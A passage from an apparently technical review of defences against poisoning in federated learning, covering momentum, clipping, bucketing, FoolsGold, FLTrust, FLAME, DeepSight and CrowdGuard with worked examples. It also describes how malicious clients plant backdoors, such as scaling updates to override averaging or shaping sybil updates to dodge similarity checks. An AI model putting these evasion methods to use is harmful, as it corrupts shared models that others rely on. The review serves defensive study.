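1. Each client keeps a running average of its own gradients, m ← βm + (1 − β)g, where g is the new gradient and β is a number just below 1.
2. The client sends m to the server instead of g.
3. The server applies a robust rule to these running averages.

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten rounds, and an honest client's noise shrinks to about 23% of its original size. A malicious client that still shifts by one original standard deviation is more than four of the new standard deviations from the mean. It can reduce its shift to fit the narrower spread, but then it does correspondingly less harm.

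This protection depends on the same clients being malicious throughout. If the malicious set could change in every round, the lower bound would also apply to methods with memory. Momentum also needs clients that take part regularly, so it can't be used in most large phone deployments.

The server still needs a robust rule for step 3, and Karimireddy and colleagues found that the usual rules can fail even without attackers. They trained on images of digits, with half as many examples in each class as in the one before, and clients sent gradients from single images. Krum, the median and the geometric median reached at most 75% accuracy, which a model can reach by learning only the two most common classes. Most gradients came from those two classes, and the rules treated the rest as outliers.

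They therefore proposed centred clipping, which limits how far each client can pull the result but excludes nobody. The server starts from a guess v, normally the previous round's aggregate, and calculates

v ← v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖)

The server counts a client's difference from the guess v in full if its length is at most τ, and otherwise shortens it to τ. In the earlier example, four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 and a malicious one sends 10. With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the differences are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 9, and the server cuts the 9 to 0.5. The differences then add up to 0.8, so the new value is 1.0 + 0.8/5 = 1.16, compared with an honest mean of 1.075. Any value of 1.5 or more from the malicious client would give the same result.

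One pass is usually enough, and the work grows in proportion to the number of clients. The authors add that a single pass is compatible with secure aggregation, since the server needs only a sum. But the clients would then have to clip their own updates, and a malicious client could skip the clipping.

The proof for momentum covers any rule whose expected squared error is at most cδρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates and c is a constant. The average squared gradient over T rounds then shrinks roughly as

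√( (σ² / T) · (1/n + cδ) )

so the error that no memoryless method can remove now disappears with enough training. With c = 1, 50 clients and 10% of them malicious, the bracket rises from 0.02 to 0.12, and training needs about six times as many rounds as without attackers. For centred clipping, however, the proof gives c = 4,000, which would mean some 20,000 times as many rounds, and it covers malicious shares only up to 10%. The authors did not try to optimise these constants, but the same gap between theory and practice that Fang and colleagues exploited is still there.

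The practical case therefore rests on experiments. These used CIFAR-10 and 25 clients, of which five were malicious in most tests and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule. Centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy reached without attackers, even against small coordinated shifts.

### Bucketing

All of this assumed that honest clients draw from the same data. *Clip21* (2023) points out that centred clipping relies on this assumption to find the honest clients. In a companion paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi studied clients with different data and found an attack that no inspection of a single update can detect. The malicious clients all copy one honest client. Each update they send is genuine, but the copied client now counts several times, and rules that look for a typical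 update tend to ignore the other honest clients.

Bucketing makes the inputs more alike before the rule combines them:

1. In each round, the server shuffles the updates at random and divides them into small groups of s.
2. It averages the updates in each group.
3. It applies a robust rule to the group averages.

Chen and colleagues' batches for the geometric median work in much the same way, but here the groups are small and change at random, and the server can average them before applying any aggregation rule. In the earlier example of ten honest hospitals, four send 1 and six send 0, so the median is 0. If the server first averages random pairs, the median of the five averages is 0.5 in about 95% of cases and 0 otherwise. The true mean is 0.4, so 0.5 is slightly high, but it lets the model learn from the four hospitals.

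Averaging inputs in groups of s divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. But one malicious client contaminates its whole group, so the malicious share can rise by up to a factor of s. With 25 clients in pairs, five malicious clients can contaminate five of the 13 groups, raising the malicious share from 20% to 38%. The table gives accuracy on non-IID digits with and without pairing. The tests without attackers used 20 clients and a few dominant classes, while those with the copying attack used 25 clients, five of them malicious, and balanced classes.

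| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with pairs | Copying attack | Copying attack, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Pairing helped most where the original rule had ignored the rarer clients, but Krum still performed poorly under attack. Centred clipping barely needed pairing, but its clipping threshold τ has to be chosen, and the right value depends on how much the honest clients' updates differ, which changes during training. Karimireddy and colleagues used a simple fixed formula for τ in the bucketing experiments and left automatic adjustment as an open problem.

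They proved that, with a suitable group size, Krum and the geometric median have an expected squared error of order δρ². The error therefore falls to zero when there are no malicious clients, whereas with either rule alone it may not, as in the hospital example. The bound for the coordinate-wise median is d times larger. Krum needs a malicious share below a quarter, and the two medians need one below a half. Choosing the group size requires an estimate of δ.

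### The error that no rule can remove

Momentum removes noise because a client's random errors cancel over time. A hospital with unusual patients differs from the others in the same way in every round, so averaging its past updates leaves the difference in place. Let ζ² stand for this lasting disagreement, the average squared distance between each honest client's true gradient and the mean of them all. The bucketing paper proves that for any algorithm there are cases in which the squared gradient at the end is at least of order

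δζ²

and the loss is too high by at least the order of δζ²/μ. More rounds or more gradients per client do not help.

To see why, suppose that at most two of ten clients are malicious, and the server receives eight values of 0 and two of 1. If the two clients that sent 1 are malicious, the honest mean is 0. If they are instead honest clients with rare data, and two of the eight that sent 0 are malicious clients copying the majority, the honest mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The server receives the same values in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.125 in one of them. In the case with rare data, ζ² is 0.1875 and δζ² is 0.0375, which is of the same order as the smallest worst-case squared error, 0.0156.

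The example also shows why a robustness coefficient cannot be below f/(n − 2f). A robust rule must return 0 in the first case, because the honest clients there agree perfectly. Its squared error in the second case is then 0.0625, a third of the honest clients' variance of 0.1875, and f/(n − 2f) = 2/6 is also a third.

The bound can be avoided if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero together near the optimum, and a malicious update stands out more and more. The bucketing paper proves convergence to the right solution when the honest clients' disagreement is at most B² times the squared length of the average gradient, with B² < 1/(60cδ). Even with c = 1 and δ = 0.2 (20% malicious clients), B² would have to be below 1/12, so the honest gradients would have to be nearly the same throughout training. The paper treats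 a shared optimum as realistic for modern networks. It is less plausible when the same input has different correct answers for different clients, because no single model can then fit everyone.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing reaches the δζ² limit only on average over its random shuffles, and an unlucky grouping can spread malicious updates widely. *Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random groups with nearest neighbours:

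1. For each update, the server finds the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with their average.
3. It applies a robust rule to the n averages.

In the five-client example with f = 1, each honest update becomes the mean of all four honest ones, 1.075, and the malicious 10 becomes 3.35. Krum or the median then returns 1.075. With the ten hospitals and f = 2, the values of 1 become 0.5 and the values of 0 become 0.25. Both rules then return 0.25 instead of 0, so the four hospitals that sent 1 affect the result, though less than they should.

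If the original rule has a robustness coefficient κ, mixing gives a new coefficient of at most

κ′ ≤ (8f / (n − f)) · (κ + 1)

For gradient descent in which each client uses all its data, this leaves a squared gradient of order (f/n) · ζ² after long training, which matches the lower bound without depending on favourable random shuffles. The improvement is clearest when few clients are malicious. With one malicious client out of 50, a coefficient of 8 falls to at most 1.5. With ten malicious clients, 8 is the paper's bound for Krum and becomes 18, so the formula guarantees no improvement over Krum alone.

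Mixing did much better in the paper's experiments than this bound suggests. The experiments used momentum and a dataset of digits divided very unevenly among 17 clients, four of them malicious. The table shows each method's accuracy under whichever of five attacks lowered it most. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
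| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Bucketing made the geometric median worse, probably because four malicious clients can contaminate four of only nine pairs. Results for the worst attack matter because the geometric median with bucketing scored 96% against flipped labels but 40% against the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough*. Even the best combination lost 19 points on one of the easiest datasets. Mixing also requires the server to know the number of malicious clients, f, and to compare every pair of updates, as Krum does.

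Later theory has improved constants without changing the lower bound. In the case with ten malicious clients, for example, Bareilles and colleagues' bound for Multi-Krum is 4.4, well below the 18 that the mixing formula gives for Krum.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *PoisonedFL*, argue that earlier attacks were weaker than they could have been because malicious clients coordinated only within each round. Their attack coordinates clients across rounds. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack on robust rules that requires no collusion between malicious clients. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, write that updates close to honest ones in distance and angle can still degrade the model while escaping detection. They also consider malicious clients that decide in each round whether to attack, so the number of poisoned updates varies and no fixed value of f fits every round.

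## Excluding or down-weighting clients by one metric, 2016 to 2026

Robust aggregation applies one formula to all the updates. The server can instead compute a number, or metric, from each client's update or model, and then exclude clients with suspicious values or give them less weight. The earliest metrics need only the updates, while several later ones also need a small dataset held by the server.

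### Clusters of parameter values

Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, started from the observation that poisoned data strongly shifts the values of a few parameters. Their defence, Auror, looks for those parameters first and for the malicious clients second:

1. For each parameter, the server splits the clients into two groups according to the gradients they sent early in training. It uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
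2. It keeps only the parameters for which the centres of the two groups are further apart than a threshold, and marks the smaller group for each one as suspicious.
3. It excludes every client that is in the suspicious group for more than half of these parameters, and retrains the model without them.

They tested Auror on handwritten digits with 30 clients. Each malicious client filled its dataset with copies of one digit under a wrong label. With 30% of clients malicious and no defence, the attack succeeded on 96% of the targeted digits on average, and overall accuracy fell by 24 points. Auror caught every malicious client, which brought the success rate below 5% and left accuracy three points lower than without an attack. In one run it kept 64 parameters, all in the network's last layer. The honest clients that fell in the smaller group most often did so for only three of these parameters.

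Auror works only if most clients are honest and the honest clients' values lie close together. K-means always returns two groups, even when every client is honest. In the earlier example of ten honest hospitals, the four that treat the rarer disease would form the smaller group for any parameter that helps to recognise that disease. If most of the parameters with widely separated groups were of this kind, Auror would exclude all four hospitals.

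An attacker can also evade Auror by poisoning less data. When 20% of clients were malicious and each poisoned a fifth of its data, Auror detected all of them. When each poisoned only 14%, it detected none, and the model misread 34% of 5s, the targeted digit, as 3s. Shen and colleagues consider this rate too low to meet the attacker's goal, but few operators would accept a model with that many errors.

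### Similarity between clients

An honest majority is hard to guarantee if one person can register many fake clients, known as sybils. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) showed that an attacker may need only a few. They gave each of ten honest clients the images of a different digit, so only one had any 1s, and added two sybils that labelled 1s as 7s. The final model classified 96% of 1s as 7s, even though the honest clients outnumbered the sybils five to one.

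Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that sybils resemble one another more than honest clients do, because they all pursue the same goal. It measures resemblance by cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

This is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds and calculates the similarity cᵢⱼ between the totals of clients i and j. A client's score is then

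aᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ cᵢⱼ

so a client with a near-copy scores close to 0. The server divides all scores by the highest one and turns each into a weight, ln(a / (1 − a)) + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. Before scoring, a "pardoning" step protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. If client j's closest match is closer than client i's, the server multiplies cᵢⱼ by the ratio of i's highest similarity to j's.

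Suppose that two sybils have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.2 with an honest client. Pardoning reduces the honest client's similarity to 0.2 × 0.2/0.9, or about 0.04. The honest client then scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and each sybil scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Dividing both scores by the higher one gives 1 and about 0.10. The honest client's weight is 1. The formula gives each sybil −1.6, which the cut-off raises to 0.

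FoolsGold doesn't need to know the number of attackers, and it tends to work better when there are more of them. It stopped 990 sybils from overpowering ten honest clients. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also found FoolsGold much more resistant to sybils than plain averaging on CIFAR-10.

FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. On a network intrusion dataset, it penalised an honest client for supposedly colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum with f = 1. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and five sybils at once, which neither method managed alone.

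Similar data can also make honest clients look like sybils, mainly when only some clients are alike. If every client's closest match has a similarity of 0.7, all scores are 0.3, and dividing by the highest score restores everyone to full weight. Consistent with this, attack success stayed below 1% when Fung and colleagues gave all clients samples of the same data. But if two children's hospitals have a similarity of 0.7 and the other clients resemble nobody, both hospitals get a weight of 0.

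An attacker who knows the defence can make its sybils look different from each other. In one strategy, two sybils work as a pair. One adds random noise to its update and the other subtracts the same noise, so the updates look dissimilar but their sum is unchanged. FoolsGold can counter this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions, since noise there would interfere with the attack. In a second strategy, the sybils calculate their own similarity and send poisoned updates only when it is low. With a very strict similarity limit, this strategy took at least ten sybils for each honest client that held the targeted class, compared with just over one without a defence. FoolsGold therefore forces the attacker to use more sybils, but fake accounts may be cheap. It also needs a history of each client, which large phone deployments mostly lack.

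### Update length

A backdoor planted by one client normally fades when the server averages its update with many others. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) prevented this by scaling up the update. With n equally weighted clients and a current global model G, the attacker trains a backdoored model X and sends n(X − G). This is the calculation from the one-parameter example, except that the attacker doesn't need to know the other updates, because late in training they are small and partly cancel out. The new global model is therefore close to X. One attacker in one round achieved 100% backdoor accuracy. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, eight malicious clients were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy, whereas an attack that only poisoned data needed 400.

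The scaled update is very long, so an obvious metric is its length. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, considered a server that ignores every update longer than a bound M. They assumed that the attacker knows M and stays just below it, in which case the server may as well shorten long updates instead of discarding them:

Uᵢ ← Uᵢ / max(1, ‖Uᵢ‖ / M)

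With 30 clients per round and M = 3, one attacker can then move the average by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round.

Sun and colleagues tested a bound on update length using digits from 3,383 writers, with one attacker in every round trying to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. Adding a little random noise to the aggregate made the looser bound more effective. The server therefore has to set the bound close to the lengths of honest updates, but the paper offers no method for choosing it. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot measure the length of each update, so clients would have to prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough.

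The right bound also depends on the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) found that a bound of 10 cut backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%, but left it at 60% to 70% for three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments.

A bound on update length slows the attacker, but small steps in the same direction still add up over many rounds unless something counteracts them. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, and their updates helped to undo the backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) therefore used inputs that honest clients rarely or never have. In one test, the attacker trained the model to label pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, keeping the poisoned model within a fixed distance of the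 global model so that its update passed the length check. Few honest clients had such pictures to correct the error. Lowering the bound further would slow the attack but also shorten honest updates.

### Error and loss on the server's data

All the metrics so far compare clients with one another or with a fixed limit. If the server has some clean data, it can instead test whether an update makes the model better or worse. Fang and colleagues proposed this as a defence against their own attacks. For each client, the server builds the global model once with that client's update and once without it, and compares the two on validation data. Error-based rejection removes the f updates that raise the error rate most. Loss-based rejection does the same with the loss, which also reflects changes in the model's confidence too small to change a prediction.

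Both versions require the server to know f. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the paper that proposed the method, describes the method as ineffective in many cases. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) later tested a loss-based version with 90% of clients malicious and seven kinds of attack running at once. It reached 98% accuracy on traffic signs but only 10% on digits, which is no better than guessing. In a smaller test with seven malicious clients and one honest one, the server used one client's update per round and picked a malicious client in five of ten rounds. Accuracy again ended at about 10%. These were harsh conditions, since the validation set for digits had only about seven images.

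Backdoors are a more basic problem for validation loss, because clean validation data contains no triggers. A backdoored update may even lower the loss, since the attacker can train on ordinary examples as well as triggered ones.

### Agreement with a server update

FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses the server's data to produce a reference update. The server collects a root dataset, typically of 100 clean examples, and trains the global model on it in each round exactly as a client would. The result is a server update U₀. Each client receives a trust score

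TSᵢ = max(0, cos(Uᵢ, U₀))

so an update that points away from the server's has no influence. The server rescales the remaining updates to the length of its own and takes their weighted average:

G′ = G + (1 / Σ TSᵢ) · Σ TSᵢ · (‖U₀‖ / ‖Uᵢ‖) · Uᵢ

In a model with two parameters, suppose that the server update is (2, 0) and that four clients take part.

| Client | Update | Length | Trust score | Rescaled update |
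|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| B, honest | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| C, malicious | (−50, 0) | 50 | 0 | none |
| D, malicious | (60, −80) | 100 | 0.6 | (1.2, −1.6) |

The trust scores add up to 2, and the weighted average is (1.36, −0.48), whereas the plain mean would have been (3.45, −19.15). Client C has no effect, and the great length of client D's update does not increase its influence. But D still shifts the result because its direction matches the server's as closely as A's does. Without D, the weighted average would have been (1.43, 0).

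The root dataset removes the need for an honest majority because the server no longer has to infer from the clients what an honest update looks like. In the previous section's example, a server that received eight values of 0 and two of 1 had no way to determine which group was honest. A clean sample of its own provides that evidence. The formula also limits the damage that any number of malicious clients can do. Every update with nonzero weight has the same length as U₀ and lies within 90 degrees of it, so its distance from U₀ is at most √2 · ‖U₀‖. The same bound holds for any weighted average of these updates.

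This limit is loose, however. If nearly all clients were malicious, they could send updates almost at right angles to the server's and move the model while it learned almost nothing, so FLTrust still needs some honest clients. Cao and colleagues proved that the final error is bounded for any number of malicious clients, but the proof assumes strongly convex losses and a root dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. Ignoring constants, the bound grows with √(d/N₀), where N₀ is the size of the root dataset. For the digit network and 100 examples, this factor is about 129, so the theorem guarantees little for a model of that size.

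FLTrust did much better in experiments. On all six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious, its error rate under untargeted attacks was at most four percentage points higher than that of plain averaging with no attack. Scaled-up backdoors had an attack success rate of at most 3%. Cao and colleagues also designed an untargeted attack against FLTrust's formula, and the method withstood it with roughly 40% to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset. The clients still contributed most of what the model learned. On non-IID digits, training on the root dataset alone gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

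These results used a representative root dataset. Cao and colleagues also tested what happens when too many of its examples come from one class. The table shows the test error, and in the attacked cases 20% of clients are malicious. An error of 90% is no better than guessing, and the root dataset is balanced when that class's share is 10%.

| Share of root examples from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
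|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 80% |
| Digits, fitted attack | 6% | 8% | 13% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, fitted attack | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate bias in the root dataset did little harm, but at 80% bias the CIFAR-10 model failed even without an attacker. A biased root dataset produces a server update that points in the wrong direction, and FLTrust then gives higher scores to clients whose updates point the same way. Honest clients whose data differs from the server's get low scores. If the root dataset had no cases of the rare disease in the hospital example, updates that help to recognise it could be nearly at right angles to the server's and get almost no weight.

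Even a small representative sample may be hard to obtain. Cao and colleagues mention that Google has employees type on Gboard to create such data, but a technology company's employees probably don't write like its users in general. If the server had a good sample of everyone's data, it would have less need for federated learning. The root dataset must also be free of poisoning, because a single insider who tampers with it could mislead the server in every round.

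### Smaller or less representative server data

Two later methods try to manage with less or worse data. FedGuard, the defence of Jiang and colleagues, uses a server dataset of only 0.01% of the total, about seven images for digits, and tests whether each client has learned it. The idea comes from membership inference, a privacy attack that exploits the fact that models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. The method has two stages:

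1. Before federated training begins, the server makes many copies of its few images and trains 100 models on them, some normally and some with known attacks. It picks one of the normal models as a reference. A standard classifier then learns to separate normal from attacked models by how far their confidence on these images differs from the reference model's.
2. During federated training, all clients must add the same images to their own data. The server runs each returned model on the images and excludes those that the classifier judges malicious.

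With 30 clients, 90% of them malicious, and very uneven data, FedGuard reached 93% accuracy on digits and 87% on traffic signs. Plain averaging without attackers reached 97% and 99%. FLTrust reached only 27% on digits and 0.3% on traffic signs, but Jiang and colleagues gave it a root dataset of the same tiny size, with fewer images than there are classes. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how FLTrust would perform with the 100 examples it was designed for.

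FedGuard's main weakness is that every malicious client receives the test images. An attacker could train on these images properly and add a backdoor that leaves the model's confidence on them unchanged. FedGuard detected an ordinary backdoor, one of the seven attacks in the experiments, but none of the seven involved an attacker who tried to pass the check. The server had also trained its classifier on known attacks.

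Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, accept server data that is clearly different from the clients'. For a task of recognising handwritten letters and digits, they gave the server 900 images generated from a cursive computer font. Training on these alone gave at most about 22% accuracy. The server uses them in two ways. It first filters the clients' updates, either by keeping those within 90 degrees of the direction that lowers its own loss, or by ranking them with the score

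sᵢ = −⟨Uᵢ, g₀⟩ − ρ‖Uᵢ‖²

and discarding the lower half. Here g₀ is the gradient of the server's loss at the current global model, and ρ is a small constant. The score estimates how much the update would reduce the server's loss, with a penalty for length. The server then takes the geometric median of the remaining updates, limits its length and trains the resulting model briefly on its own data. This last step is called server learning. The table shows accuracy with and without it, with 20 clients per round and highly non-IID data.

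| Malicious clients | Server learning | No filter | Angle filter | Loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | no | 81% | 69% | 67% |
| 30% | yes | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| 60% | no | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| 60% | yes | 8% | 38% | 77% |

Without server learning, both filters made results worse when 30% of clients were malicious. The geometric median can handle that share alone, and Mai and colleagues suggest that the filters removed useful honest updates. At 60%, a typical round has 12 malicious clients and eight honest ones. The loss filter discards ten updates, and at least eight of these must be malicious to leave the median with an honest majority. The filter evidently removed enough malicious updates often enough only when server learning kept the model on course. On CIFAR-10, the same combination reached at most 45% accuracy with 60% malicious clients and equally uneven data, compared with about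 71% without attackers.

In some runs with the angle filter, the model settled at a point that suited the server's data, after which the filter rejected every client's update and learning stopped. The loss filter avoids this because it always keeps half the updates. Mai and colleagues tested only clients that reversed their updates or shifted their labels, so their results do not show how well either filter would work against an attacker who had studied it.

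### One known number is one constraint

An attacker who knows the metric can treat it as a constraint and optimise everything else, because limiting one number still leaves an update with many parameters a lot of freedom. Sun and colleagues trained a backdoored model in stages and pulled it back within the length limit after each stage. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the two-part loss described at the start, and their backdoored models evaded detectors that measured the cosine similarity between each submitted model and the global one. Keeping the metric secret may not help much, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found for most robust rules.

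How much a constraint hinders an attacker depends on whether the attack needs the values it rules out. Evading Auror means poisoning less data, which weakens the attack, and evading FoolsGold takes more sybils. Requiring low loss on clean data hardly hinders a backdoor attacker, because a good backdoor preserves ordinary accuracy anyway. FLTrust withstood an attack fitted to its formula, but that attack was untargeted and so had to work against the direction that FLTrust measures. The backdoor attack in the same experiments was a standard one that was not designed to raise its trust score. A backdoor that also improves ordinary accuracy could agree well with the server update, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

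A server can add constraints by applying several metrics in one round or by following a client's behaviour over many rounds, as FLDetector does. The extra checks help only if the attacker cannot satisfy them all with the same update.

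## Inspecting what a client's model has learned, 2021 to 2026

A defender can also look for the backdoor itself, because a backdoored update may have an ordinary length and direction. In *MARS*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) compared the updates in a round with 16 honest clients and four malicious ones that used the 3DFed attack. The cosine similarity between backdoored and honest updates was about −0.08, while pairs of honest updates had similarities as low as −0.54 and as high as 0.77. The backdoored updates could also be shorter than the honest ones. Accuracy on clean data does not reveal a backdoor either.

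A backdoored model must turn the trigger into the attacker's chosen output, and this may leave traces in the labels the model favours, in its hidden layers or in the sensitivity of its neurons. Most of the methods below look for such traces. FLAME, the earliest, still relies on angle and length, but it was also designed to counter backdoored models that pass its filter.

### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, reasoned that no filter can catch every backdoored model, because the attacker controls both the angle and the length of its updates. Their defence has three steps:

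1. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates and clusters the clients with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and treats isolated points as outliers. A cluster must contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one. The server excludes everyone outside it.
2. It finds the median length S of all the updates, including the excluded ones, and shortens any remaining update that is longer than S.
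3. It averages the remaining updates and adds random noise with standard deviation σ = λS to every parameter.

If five updates have lengths 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40, then S is 2 and the update of length 40 is shortened to 2. When most clients are honest, S stays within the range of honest lengths and follows them as they shrink during training. Nobody therefore has to choose a fixed bound, whereas Sun and colleagues did.

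FLAME's clustering rule addresses a weakness in Auror, which always splits clients into two groups. An attacker can defeat Auror by having a few malicious clients send random updates. These form one group, which leaves the backdoored updates in the other with the honest ones. In FLAME, both kinds of malicious update should fall outside the majority cluster.

The noise formula comes from differential privacy, a framework that limits how much any one training record can affect the result:

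λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee but require more noise. Nguyen and colleagues treat a model with enough differential privacy as free of backdoors by definition. Their proof that filtering and clipping reduce the noise required covers only linear models, so for neural networks they rely on experiments. In one experiment, the model learned to detect malware in the network traffic of smart-home devices, and 40 of the 100 clients were malicious. Noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at σ = 0.1, where accuracy fell to 54%. After filtering and clipping, σ = 0.01 was enough to remove it, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

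FLAME reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 82% to 0% against a scaled backdoor trained with an evasion term, with almost no loss of accuracy. Against a backdoor that used rare inputs, it reduced attack success from 43% to 4%, but accuracy fell by five points.

In another test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a different share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that no clear gap separated them from the honest clients. The reported rates imply that the filter alone kept all 80 malicious clients and excluded about 80 of the 120 honest ones, and the backdoor succeeded every time. Adding clipping and noise reduced its success rate to zero, although about two thirds of the accepted updates were still malicious.

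The main drawback of FLAME's filter is that it excludes honest clients. Wan and colleagues tested it with 16 honest and four malicious clients per round, as did Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) in *FedSurrogate*. In most of these tests, it excluded all four malicious clients and 31% to 32% of the honest ones. That is about five of the 16 (31.25%), as one would expect if the cluster contained only the 11 clients needed for a majority.

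In tests by Abacha and colleagues, FLAME kept average attack success below 2% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But its accuracy was lower than plain averaging's, by 6.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 points on CIFAR-100. Nguyen and colleagues had found a much smaller drop in accuracy with uneven data, but they measured it on a model already close to convergence, when leaving out honest clients does less harm.

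### DeepSight

In *DeepSight*, Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) set out to avoid excluding honest clients with unusual data. They tested an early version of FLAME on word prediction with Reddit posts, where ten of 100 clients were malicious. This version stopped the backdoor but excluded 39 honest clients along with the ten malicious ones, so only 20.4% of the clients it excluded were malicious.

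DeepSight estimates how varied a client's training labels were. Clipping stops the attacker from simply multiplying a weak backdoor, so the attacker has to fill much of the client's dataset with triggered examples, all of which have the same target label. This shows in the model's output layer, which has one neuron for each label, because training changes the neurons of frequent labels most. For each output neuron i, the server adds up the absolute changes in its parameters to get an energy Eᵢ, and then calculates

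Cᵢ = Eᵢ² / Σⱼ Eⱼ²

It counts the labels for which Cᵢ exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 1% of the client's largest value or, if there are fewer than 100 labels, that value divided by the number of labels. A client is suspicious if its count is below half the median count.

With ten labels, for example, the threshold is a tenth of the largest squared energy. If an honest client's energies lie between 5 and 10, the smallest squared energy is at least 25/100 of the largest, so all ten labels count. A backdoored client might have an energy of 20 for the target label and 5 for each of the others. The squared energies of those nine labels are only 25/400, or about 6%, of the largest, so the client's count is one. That is suspicious if most clients have a count of ten, but an honest clinic that treats only one disease would look suspicious too.

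DeepSight therefore filters clients in groups. It clusters them separately by their C values, by the angles between the changes to their output-layer biases, and by their models' responses to random inputs. To measure these responses, the server feeds 20,000 random inputs to each client's model and to the global model, and averages the ratio of the two predicted probabilities for each label. The inputs needn't be realistic, because a backdoor tends to raise the probability of its target label across inputs in general. The server combines the three clusterings and removes any cluster in which at least a third of the clients are suspicious, so the one-disease clinic stays only if enough of the clients grouped with it look normal.

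Finally, the server clips the remaining updates to the median length, as in FLAME, but adds no noise. The server needs no data of its own, but it needs access to individual updates, and most clients must be honest.

In the Reddit and malware detection tests, DeepSight excluded every malicious client and no honest one, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%. The filter and the clipping compensated for each other's weaknesses. The table shows the attack success rate in malware detection, averaged over nine device types, when the attacker tried to hide different numbers of malware behaviours at once.

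| Behaviours hidden | No defence | Clipping only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 41.5% | 0.6% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 1.1% |

A backdoor with many behaviours makes the training data varied enough to pass the filter, but it is harder to train and clipping weakens it. Similarly, when only 5% of each malicious client's data was poisoned, the filter missed all 25 malicious clients, but the complete defence still kept attack success at zero.

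Rieger and colleagues also tried to evade their own method. An attacker that left the output layer unchanged could not train the backdoor. Another imitated honest models' responses to random inputs, which defeated the clustering based on those responses but not the other two.

The suspicion test compares each client with the median, so it fails when honest datasets are as uniform as poisoned ones. If every honest client has examples of only one label, the median count may be one, and no client can fall below half of that.

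### CrowdGuard

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, pointed out this weakness and proposed using the other clients' data, since the server has none. The server sends all the local models to the clients. Each client then acts as a validator and runs the models on its own examples:

1. For every layer and example, the validator measures how far each model's output is from the global model's, using both angle and ordinary distance.
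2. It divides these distances by those of its own model, which it assumes to be clean. It then subtracts one, squares the result while keeping the sign, and averages over the examples of each label.
3. It condenses the results into one number per model with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many measurements.
4. It tests whether the numbers above the median are distributed like those below it. If they differ significantly, it splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as malicious and tests the rest again.

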